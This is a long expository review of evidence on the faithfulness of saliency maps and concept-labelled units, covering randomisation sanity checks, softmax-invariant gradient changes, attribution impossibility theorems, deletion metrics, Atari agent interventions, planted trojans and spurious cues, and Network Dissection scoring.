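Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of comparing a trained network's maps with a random network's depends partly on the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network may well respond to it too. The correct map for both networks would then highlight the digit, and we could not judge the method by how similar the two maps are. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since most show one centred object.

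So Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the two correct maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In another, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted only the relevant object for the trained networks, as the plain gradient did, but highlighted both photographs for a random network.

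This refutes the strong reading of the earlier result, that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. The evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but the contrast in them is clear. For an ordinary photograph of one object, though, the map would look much the same with or without training, so a user couldn't tell from it whether the network had been trained. Yona and Greenfeld keep the principle that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods pass on their tasks.

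### Noise, and layers that stay in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that two kinds of test rank saliency methods differently. In one, they blurred the 30 regions that a map scored highest, one after another, and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on this test, but all three beat it in tests that randomise the network's weights. Binder and colleagues give two reasons to distrust a ranking based on random weights.

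One is that noise scores well. A common measure of similarity between maps, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between two maps $A$ and $B$, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure static have a covariance near zero, so the factor is tiny and the method appears to depend heavily on the weights. In Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration, the index between a gradient map and random noise averaged 0.0003. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

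Randomising a network from the top down leaves its lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no higher layer can, so a faithful map shows the lake as dark both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one activation is five times another and both get random weights from the same bell curve centred on zero. When the larger one's contribution is positive, it exceeds the smaller one's about 94% of the time. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the originals, so it was correct that the map barely changed.

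Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass the randomization test, but by the structural similarity index its maps stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and follow the activations of a high layer, so they contain little noise to lower the similarity. Binder and colleagues recommend treating the test as pass or fail, because it can show whether random weights affect a map but not which of two passing methods is better. They also point out that nobody deploys a network with half its layers random, so it isn't clear what practical quality a finer score would measure.

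### A shared term in every class score

Even a map that depends on the trained weights may not show how the network tells classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this from the last step of an ordinary classifier. The network computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

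$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Now add the same function $g(x)$ to every score. It can be any function of the image. Then

$$\frac{e^{f_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{f_i}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \nabla (f_i + g) = \nabla f_i + \nabla g$$

The network's probabilities and decisions are the same for every image. But every score has a new gradient, which can take any form because $g$ is arbitrary. Saliency methods commonly use this gradient.

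For example, the three-pixel classifier from the first section had the score $4h_1 - h_2$ for "dog". Suppose it also has a second class, "cat", with the score $h_2$. For the image (0.9, 0.8, 0.5), the scores are 2.3 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat", and the probability of "dog" is 86%. Adding $g(x) = 10x_3$ to both scores gives 7.3 and 5.5. The difference is still 1.8, so the probability is still 86%. But the gradient of the "dog" score changes from (4, 4, −1) to (4, 4, 9). The third pixel is now the brightest on the map and has a positive sign, although brightening it makes "dog" less likely in both versions.

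*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) makes this change to VGG19, a standard photograph classifier, by adding a term that depends only on the top-left corner of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM then highlighted that corner when used to locate either a football or a dog, though the network's outputs stayed the same. The randomisation tests do not detect this problem. In the three-pixel example, the 10 is one of the weights, and replacing it with a random number changes the map, so the map passes the tests.

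Computing the gradient from the probability instead of the score removes $g$, and the maps that Lerma and Lucas computed this way did not change. This is a better choice, but it does not completely solve the problem. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a ripple of tiny height and very high frequency to the loss (the penalty computed from the probabilities) barely changes the loss's value but alters its gradient. For example, a ripple 0.001 high with a frequency of 10,000 can change the gradient at a pixel by as much as 10.

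These constructions show what is possible, and leave open why ordinary networks give such orderly maps. Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that the score also works as a rough model of what images of a class look like. If we read $e^{f_i(x)}$ as proportional to how probable image $x$ is among images of class $i$, then

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) = \nabla_x f_i(x)$$

On this reading, the gradient points towards images more typical of the class. A change that makes a picture more typical of dogs may make it equally more typical of cats, and then it doesn't help distinguish dogs from cats.

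Srinivas and Fleuret tested the hypothesis on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by training some networks to improve this implicit model and one to worsen it. They then replaced each image's lowest-scoring pixels with its mean colour and measured how much accuracy fell. The networks with an improved implicit model gave better maps than the standard network, and the one with a worsened model gave the worst. The improved networks' maps were also better than the standard network's own at identifying pixels that could be removed with little effect on the standard network's accuracy. This is decent evidence that much of the structure in a gradient map comes from how the images in a class look. They call the hypothesis a possible cause, and say they don't know why ordinary training would produce such a model.

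### The impossibility theorems

These objections concern particular methods or tests, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers every method that is both complete and linear. It proves that such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, provided the class of models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. A method is complete if the importance values add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for a baseline. It is linear if the map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method from game theory.

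A model with one input shows the kind of thing that can go wrong. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since there is only one feature, every complete method must give it an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a slight increase in the input raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Anyone predicting the direction of the change from the attribution has to guess, whereas running each model once more at a slightly larger input shows the direction.

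The theorems apply to specific uses, including describing behaviour near an input, finding spurious features and advising someone how to get a different decision. They show that a method *can* fail at these uses, not that it fails on every network. They also don't cover methods that lack either property. In the three-pixel classifier, for example, the values of the gradient add up to 7, while the score for the image exceeds the score for a black image by 2.3. The gradient is therefore not complete, so the theorems don't apply to it, but that isn't evidence that it is reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the task and then considering whether to evaluate the model many times, since this can outperform complicated attribution methods.

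Later papers describe the result differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is broader than the statement about complete and linear methods. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes it as a result about highly complex functions. The paper also proves separately that, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, no set of scores for individual features is adequate, but scores for groups of features can be.

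### Deletion and insertion

Researchers usually score saliency maps by evaluating the model many times, too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes the two standard measures. Deletion starts from the full image and removes the most important patches first. If the map is faithful, the network's confidence should fall quickly, so a small area under the confidence curve is good. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores patches in the same order. Confidence should then rise quickly, so a large area is good.

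Both measures require a decision about what to put in place of a removed patch. Poolpol and colleagues compared the options on a transformer (a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches) that classified breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. "Black" patches had a value far outside the range of real scans. Attention masking instead excluded the patch from the network's computation. These are some of their deletion scores, where lower is better:

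| Order of removal | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

(HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights.) With black patches, the methods do about as well as a random order, probably because the patches are so unlike real scans that they disrupt the prediction wherever they are placed. With attention masking, all three are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, whose confidence intervals overlap heavily, but the change relative to the random order is large. The network was also only 57% accurate on 116 test scans, so the ranking may not hold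 elsewhere.

They also found that averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes worsened its deletion score under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Part of a good score may therefore come from having a map for the right class, so it isn't fair to compare class-specific maps with a method that gives the same map for every class.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise plotting probabilities or accuracy on the vertical axis, because raw scores include the shared term $g$. In the altered three-pixel classifier, blanking the third pixel raises the probability of "dog" from 86% to 94%, even though it lowers the score for "dog" from 7.3 to 2.8. The drop in score alone would wrongly and strongly suggest that the pixel supports "dog".

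The conflict that Binder and colleagues noticed persists. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compares saliency methods on the photograph classifier VGG16 using pixel flipping, which also alters pixels in order of importance. Guided Backpropagation scored 2.30 in its best setting, where higher is better. A random map scored 1.59, ahead of both occlusion (1.22) and Grad-CAM++, a successor of Grad-CAM (1.25). The score probably rewards maps with fine detail, since it would be odd if a random map explained the network better than sliding a grey square over the image does. Guided Backpropagation may also benefit from its resemblance to an edge detector, since destroying an object's outlines should hurt almost any classifier. Testing an edge detector with the same measure would show how much of the score requires no knowledge of the network.

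### Larger and pretrained networks

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether better networks give better maps. They used 11 networks of 7 to 303 million weights, five explanation methods and three image collections: chest X-rays with COVID-19, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays with a collapsed lung. People had outlined the relevant region in the images. The main score is the share of the map's top-ranked pixels that fall inside the outline, using as many pixels as the outline contains.

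The largest network was significantly best in 11 of 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes within a family. Smaller networks did as well or better in another 31, and the remaining 48 showed no significant difference. Most differences were small. Pretraining on a large image collection also had no consistent effect on this overlap. Of 60 comparisons, 15 favoured the pretrained network and 15 favoured the one trained from scratch.

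Pretraining made the maps depend more on the weights. Cedro and Chlebus randomised ten layers of a ResNet-50 and computed one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, so 1 means no resemblance. Pretraining raised this figure from 0.85 to 0.998 for gradient maps and from 0.59 to 0.90 for Grad-CAM. But a map that depends almost entirely on the learned weights can still miss the region that people outlined.

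The collapsed-lung images are the extreme case. Most of the networks classified them fairly well, and a typical one would score a random positive image above a random negative one about 86% of the time. But at most about 3% of the top-ranked pixels lay inside the outlines. The outlines cover only 1.4% of the image on average, so a random ranking would get about 1.4%, and a small error in position can greatly reduce the overlap. Even allowing for this, the maps may be wrong, or they may correctly show that the networks use something outside the lung injury, such as an artefact of how the hospital took the image. Cedro and Chlebus lean towards the second explanation, but measuring overlap with an outline can't show which is right.

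### From a region to a concept

Randomising a network's weights tests whether a saliency map depends on them, but researchers sometimes infer more than that from a passed test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the weights of its image classifier, finds little correlation between the old and new maps, and infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a method that mixed the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, because new weights would give a new pattern.

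Suppose a better map highlights a dog's ears and changes when the weights or labels are random, and blurring the ears lowers the probability of "dog". We can then conclude that the network's output depends on those pixels, but it is the viewer who interprets them as ears. The network may be responding to the texture of fur or to a dark triangle against a bright background. A map of one photograph can't distinguish between these features because it assigns one number to each location, and all three occupy the same pixels. To tell them apart, someone has to change the scene so that one is present without the others, as researchers have done with the objects in video games.

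## Does the saliency map follow the concept when the scene is changed?

Video games suit this kind of test because a program draws each frame from a list of facts, such as where the ball is and which bricks are left. A researcher can change one fact and have the program draw the new scene. A network that plays these games is called an agent. At each step it receives the latest frames and outputs a score for every possible action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's weights so that its actions earn more reward, usually points. Researchers compute saliency maps for agents much as they do for classifiers, using action scores instead of class scores.

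### Forty-six claims from eleven papers

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, first looked at how other researchers used these maps. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and these contained 46 claims. In all 46, the researchers took the bright regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 (87%) they also inferred what the agent had learned. In one paper, researchers wrote that a driving agent "celebrates in advance", because the bright area moved from the cars to the mileage board shortly before the agent reached its goal. In another, researchers wrote that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. It is hard to think of an observation that would refute either claim.

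Only three of the 46 claims came with further evidence. In one case, the maps suggested that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so the researchers put an extra pellet next to its usual route, and the agent went past without eating it. The evidence also supported the other two claims. Claims based on saliency maps can therefore be right. However, researchers may be more likely to publish tests that support their claims, and three successes are weak evidence about the other 43.

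### Changing the game instead of the pixels

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed pattern:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

The main example comes from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top layers. Saliency maps are often bright around the tunnel, and a popular interpretation is that the agent aims at it. In the recommended form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. If this claim is right, the bright area should move when the tunnel moves.

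Not every change to the image is a fair test of such a claim. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention, all of which change the pixels:

| Intervention | State of the game | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Same | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed by accident | Teleporting the player |

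In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is meant to alter one thing but alters others too. Whether an intervention preserves the concept depends on which concept is being tested. For example, mirroring a Breakout frame preserves "tunnel" but not "tunnel on the right".

Most saliency methods distort the image, for example by blurring a patch or covering it with grey. The game never draws a half-blurred ball, so the agent never saw one in training, and its output for such a frame may reveal little about how it normally plays. A distortion can also change pixels without changing any concept. If blurring the displayed score alters the agent's action, the agent might be reading the number or merely responding to a bright shape in the corner. Replacing a score of 40 with 90 would help distinguish these two explanations. Atrey and colleagues made such changes with ToyBox, a reimplementation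 of Atari games that lets researchers set the game's state directly.

### Tunnels, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses on agents trained with the A2C algorithm. They used three kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, maps made by blurring small regions, and object maps, made by painting over a whole object with the background colour.

In Breakout, researchers shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became brighter on the map when it moved right and dimmer when it moved left. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left. When they mirrored the ball, paddle and bricks together, keeping their relative positions, the pattern around the tunnel still did not match the original. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, so the maps do not support the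 claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

The second case study used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to walk along every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could in principle memorise a route and use the score to tell how far along it is. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. The agent's total reward changed under all four alterations, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as before. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency on the object maps:

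| Alteration of the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered at every step | 0.119 |

Even the largest of these accounts for only 7.5% of the variance. (The paper's text calls all but one of the correlations insignificant, but the p-values in its appendix show the reverse: only 0.041 is insignificant. With 1,000 steps a very weak correlation can pass a significance test, so the size is more informative.)

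Altering the score changed how the agent played, so the map correctly marked those pixels as affecting the agent's actions. But the map looked much the same whether the agent survived or died early, so it could not show how the agent used the score.

Enemies seemed brighter on the map when they were close, which led to the third hypothesis, that the agent identifies nearby enemies and avoids them. Atrey and colleagues measured each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer or farther away. On the object maps, distance had practically no effect on saliency after the moves, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five enemies.

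Atrey and colleagues overstate the result when they say that there was no correlation before the intervention either. On the object maps, one enemy had a significant correlation of −0.275, meaning that it was brighter when closer. On the maps made by blurring, all five correlations were between −0.19 and −0.32. The impression that close enemies are brighter therefore had some basis in those maps. The effect nearly vanished only when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that something else in the game had produced the association.

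### What a changed map can and cannot refute

The mirrored tunnel is evidence against the agent having a general concept of "tunnel", but it may have learned a narrower one, such as "tunnel on the right". If it usually digs on the same side, it has seen few tunnels elsewhere. Its network also isn't designed to treat tunnels in different places alike. The early layers apply the same filters across the whole frame, but the next layer has separate weights for each position.

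The Breakout test also measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent might aim at the moved tunnel even though the map doesn't highlight it. To find out whether the agent's representation is narrow or the map is faulty, a researcher would have to let the agent keep playing after moving the tunnel and record where it sends the ball.

There is evidence that one of the three kinds of map was at fault. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods, including the blurring method that Atrey and colleagues used. That method scores a region by the change in all of the agent's outputs:

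$$\text{saliency} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2$$

where $\pi(I)$ is the list of action scores for the original frame and $\pi(I')$ the list after blurring the region. Suppose an agent gives "left" a score of 5 and "right" a score of 3. Blurring region A changes the scores to 4 and 4, so the agent no longer prefers "left", and the saliency of A is ½(1 + 1) = 1. Blurring region B changes them to 8 and 6, which leaves the preference as it was, but the saliency of B is ½(9 + 9) = 9. The formula rewards regions that move all the scores together, much like the shared term in a classifier's class scores.

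When Huber and colleagues randomised the weights of the output layer, which has the most direct effect on an agent's decision, the maps from the blurring method changed relatively little. After they rewrote the method's formula to count only the chosen action, the same randomisation changed the maps far more. The original formula could explain part of the mismatch between maps and behaviour in Amidar, but not all of it, because gradient maps and object maps showed a similar mismatch.

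Huber and colleagues also suggest why a displayed score is so often bright. They studied DQN agents, whose output for an action combines how good the situation is with how good that action is. The score is a useful sign of how good the situation is, and four of the five saliency methods regularly highlighted it. The fifth, SARFA, measures effects specific to the chosen action and did not highlight the score in any of the maps they inspected. The Amidar agent's score may have been bright partly for this reason. But altering the score got the agent killed, so the score must have affected its actions too.

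Atrey and colleagues tested the enemy hypothesis using horizontal plus vertical distance on the screen, but an enemy in the next passage can be close on the screen and far away along the passages. A linear correlation would also miss an agent that reacts only when an enemy is about to touch it.

These three hypotheses concern two games and one training algorithm. Atrey and colleagues chose them for being atypical, interesting or popular. Even if they had drawn them at random from the published claims, three failures out of three would exclude only failure rates below 37%. They describe their choice of agent as arbitrary and emphasize the method of testing. They conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring hypotheses but cannot establish them. That seems fair, and it could hold even if most claims based on maps were true.

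### Tests on other agents

Saliency maps have remained popular for explaining agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 entries under saliency maps and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. Several later papers changed the scene in other games or with other agents, and some of their results support the maps.

The best positive case is from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of 50 frames, rather than inspecting single maps, to find the share that falls on the ball, the paddle, the bricks and so on. They did this in Breakout for four training algorithms, with ten agents each. By the end of training, the bricks received around 60% of the saliency for DQN and QR-DQN but around 20% for A2C and PPO,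 although QR-DQN, A2C and PPO reached similar scores.

Then Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward at points during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels to the bricks, and no algorithm's agents played noticeably worse. The researchers could therefore tell from the shares of saliency which agents would fail and which change would make them fail. Three other saliency methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN rely heavily on the bricks.

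This is evidence that the maps show where an agent's decisions come from. But it also shows that the agents whose maps had the brightest bricks had not learned the human concept "brick", since a brick of another colour is still a brick. An observer who concluded from the bright bricks that an agent had learned this concept would have been wrong, even though they had correctly identified the part of the scene it relied on.

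Beylier and colleagues also built versions of Pong with two balls. In one version, agents earned reward only for hitting the first ball, and in another, they earned reward for hitting either ball. They then gave 20 trained agents per version 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents most often went for the ball that had the larger share of saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. Agents trained with a second ball that earned no reward still went for it some of the time, and their maps had shown some saliency on it.

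In ordinary Pong, saliency maps that highlighted the right objects misled people about the agent's strategy. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe agents whose maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. But the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and the agents had learned to estimate the ball's height from the paddle's. Hiding the opponent, or changing how it moves, made them play worse. The maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, but a saliency map cannot show that an agent is using one object as a stand-in for another.

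Blüml and colleagues made over 200 such changes to Atari games by editing the emulator's memory. They mostly simplified the games, for example by stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road, so that added difficulty could not explain a drop in score. People who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the altered version than on the original in 13 of 15 games. Most agents did much worse, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard ones, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. These tests did not involve saliency maps, but they show how often it would be wrong to claim that an agent "has learned to avoid the cars".

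*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports another test on Amidar. An agent that received ordinary frames scored 565 on the original game and 555 when the enemies looked like pigs, but only 150 when the player's own figure looked different. If the agent that Atrey and colleagues studied was similar, it may have made little use of what enemies look like. In that case, the lack of a link between an enemy's distance and its saliency would accurately reflect how the agent played.

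### Cues planted on purpose

In all of these games, researchers had to work out afterwards what the agent relied on. Researchers can instead train a network to rely on something known. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an early case in which researchers modified an Atari agent's input to include a hint that was correlated with the best action. The paper reports that the agent performed well and that saliency maps revealed its reliance on the hint.

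In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans, which are associations between a trigger and a wrong answer, in a network that classifies photographs. They added a trigger to a small share of the training images and changed the labels to match, so that a patch with a smiley face, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog". Each of the four patch triggers worked on at least 85% of the images it was meant for. They then tested whether 16 saliency methods highlighted the patch across 100 images. They measured the average difference per pixel between each map and an ideal map, which has the value 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere.

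Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but nearly all did worse than a blank map. Only occlusion frequently beat it. This is partly because of how the error is measured. The patch covers 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or about 8.2%. A blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels and right on the rest, so its average error is 0.082. A map with the value 0.5 on the patch and 0.05 elsewhere would clearly show the patch, but its average error is 0.082 × 0.5 + 0.918 × 0.05 ≈ 0.087, which is worse than the blank map's.

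Casper and colleagues noted that a map need not fill the whole patch to be informative, so in a revised version of the paper they instead measured each map's correlation with the ideal map. The map in my example would get a perfect score by that measure. They also added a second network, VGG19. Occlusion was again the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including the plain gradient, beat it on average, but by modest margins. So the comparison with a blank map does not explain why most methods did poorly.

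Saliency methods need an image that already contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that construct an image of the trigger from the network alone, including image optimisation of the kind described earlier. For each method, 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and people succeeded at most half the time with any single method. Optimising an image to produce the output the trigger causes worked better than optimising it to activate inner neurons associated with that output. No method generally worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as making it look like wood grain.

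### Cues that the user does not know about

Someone who suspects that a network relies on a smiley face can add one to an image and see whether the network's answer changes. Cues that nobody suspects are harder to detect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify hand X-rays by age, knee X-rays by arthritis, and photographs of dogs by breed. They planted three cues in the training images: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue was paired with one class.

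They confirmed that a network relied on its cue by adding the cue to images that it had put in other classes. If more than 85% of its answers switched to the cue's class, they called the network spurious. They called it normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the three cues. With both kinds of network they could make three comparisons, using the structural similarity index from the previous section. These are the results for the tag:

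| Maps compared | Hands, gradient | Hands, Guided Backpropagation | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network with tag in image, and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Normal network with tag in image, and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal network, no tag in image | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The top row covers a known cue, and the maps do fairly well at highlighting the tag when it is in the image and the network relies on it. The second row covers false alarms. The normal networks did not rely on the tag, but their maps highlighted it too, so a bright tag on such a map is no evidence that the network uses it. For dogs, the normal network's gradient map was even closer than the tag-reliant network's to the ideal map for a tag-reliant network.

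The bottom row simulates a user who does not know about the tag and has only ordinary images. A high number means that the spurious network's maps look normal, as they largely do for Guided Backpropagation. The numbers for the gradient are low, so the maps differ, but this may not help the user, because two normal networks might differ just as much and nothing in an untagged image suggests a tag. For the blurred background, all the methods worked poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

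Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradient over noisy copies of an image, and others saw only the network's predictions. Among people who did not know about possible spurious cues, the median rating of a network that relied on such cues was 3 with the maps and 4 without them. The maps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. Telling people about the cues did not change either median. The only group that rejected the network, with a median rating of 2, had been told about the cues and saw scores for named concepts instead of heat maps.

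Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied within the year, in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They made some heat maps that showed a planted stripe perfectly and others that were pure noise. On the comparison for unknown cues, the perfect maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996, so the scores barely distinguished the two.

They instead trained a second network to predict, from a heat map alone, whether it came from a model that relies on a cue. They trained 100 models with each cue and 100 without, on simple images of shapes, and kept 30 of each for the final test. The second network was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on images without the cue, provided they belonged to the class that the cue went with. For the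 stripe, it was right 90% of the time on such images.

Heat maps therefore contain more information about unknown cues than people get from them, and Cardozo and colleagues say that much of this information is invisible to users. But they trained their second network on 70 models that relied on the cue in question and 70 that didn't. A user who doesn't know the cue can't collect such a training set, so it remains unclear how anyone would extract the information in the situation that Adebayo and colleagues had in mind.

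### From planted cues to real ones

With ordinary images, when the maps for collapsed lungs missed the regions that people had outlined, nobody could tell whether the maps or the networks were wrong. With a planted tag, researchers know where the cue is and have measured how much the network relies on it, so they can attribute a miss to the map. They can also run the false-alarm test, which requires a network that they know does not use the cue.

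These results may not carry over well to other networks. Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create a strong association, so the trojan may be much easier to find than a real fault. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which built on their benchmark, likewise calls trojans a basic sanity check. On this view, failing to find a trojan is stronger evidence about a method than finding one, though Casper and colleagues hesitate to conclude even from a failure that a method has no value.

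Planted patches and tags are also compact and have a known outline, and heat maps work best on such cues. The methods did worst on blurred backgrounds and changes of style, and many real shortcuts are probably more like those. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. A scanner probably affects the look of the whole image, so a heat map would have no particular spot to mark.

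## Does a unit named after a concept respond to that concept?

The viewer of a heat map has to name whatever lies under the bright region, but researchers who study single units usually supply the name themselves. If they label a unit "dog", readers expect it to be active on dogs in general and on little else. Checking this requires knowing what every image in a dataset shows, including the images on which the unit is inactive.

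### Scoring a label over a whole dataset

Take 10,000 images, of which 1,000 show dogs. A researcher sets a threshold and counts a unit as active on an image when its activation is higher. Suppose the unit is active on 100 images and 60 of them show dogs. Then

$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{60}{100} = 0.60, \qquad P(\text{active} \mid \text{dog}) = \frac{60}{1{,}000} = 0.06$$

Intersection over union (IoU) combines the two. It divides the number of images that activate the unit and show a dog by the number that do either:

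$$\text{IoU} = \frac{60}{100 + 1{,}000 - 60} \approx 0.058$$

Of the 100 images that activate the unit, 60 show dogs and 40 don't, and the unit is inactive on 940 of the 1,000 dog images. Its top 20 images could still all show dogs, in which case a figure of those 20 would show none of these errors. The unit does have a real association with dogs, though, because 100 images drawn at random would include only about 10 dogs.

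IoU can never be higher than the smaller of the two shares, because

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active})} + \frac{1}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept})} - 1$$

Plain accuracy makes the unit look much better. The unit correctly classifies 60 dog images and 8,960 other images, or 90.2% of the total, but a unit that was never active would score 90%.

### Network Dissection

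Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues used to count concepts in rotated layers, computes IoU over pixels instead of images. It marks the regions where a unit's activation is in the top 0.5% and names the unit after the labelled concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

An IoU of 0.04 is a low standard for a detector. Suppose a concept covers 0.5% of the image area and the unit's marked regions also cover 0.5%. Reaching 0.04 then requires only 7.7% of the marked area to show the concept. This is about 15 times what chance would give, but the other 92.3% can show something else. The same standard is hard to meet for large concepts. If "sky" covers 10% of the area, a unit that marks 0.5% cannot exceed an IoU of 0.05, even if everything it marks is sky. A low IoU can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the threshold marks too little of the image.

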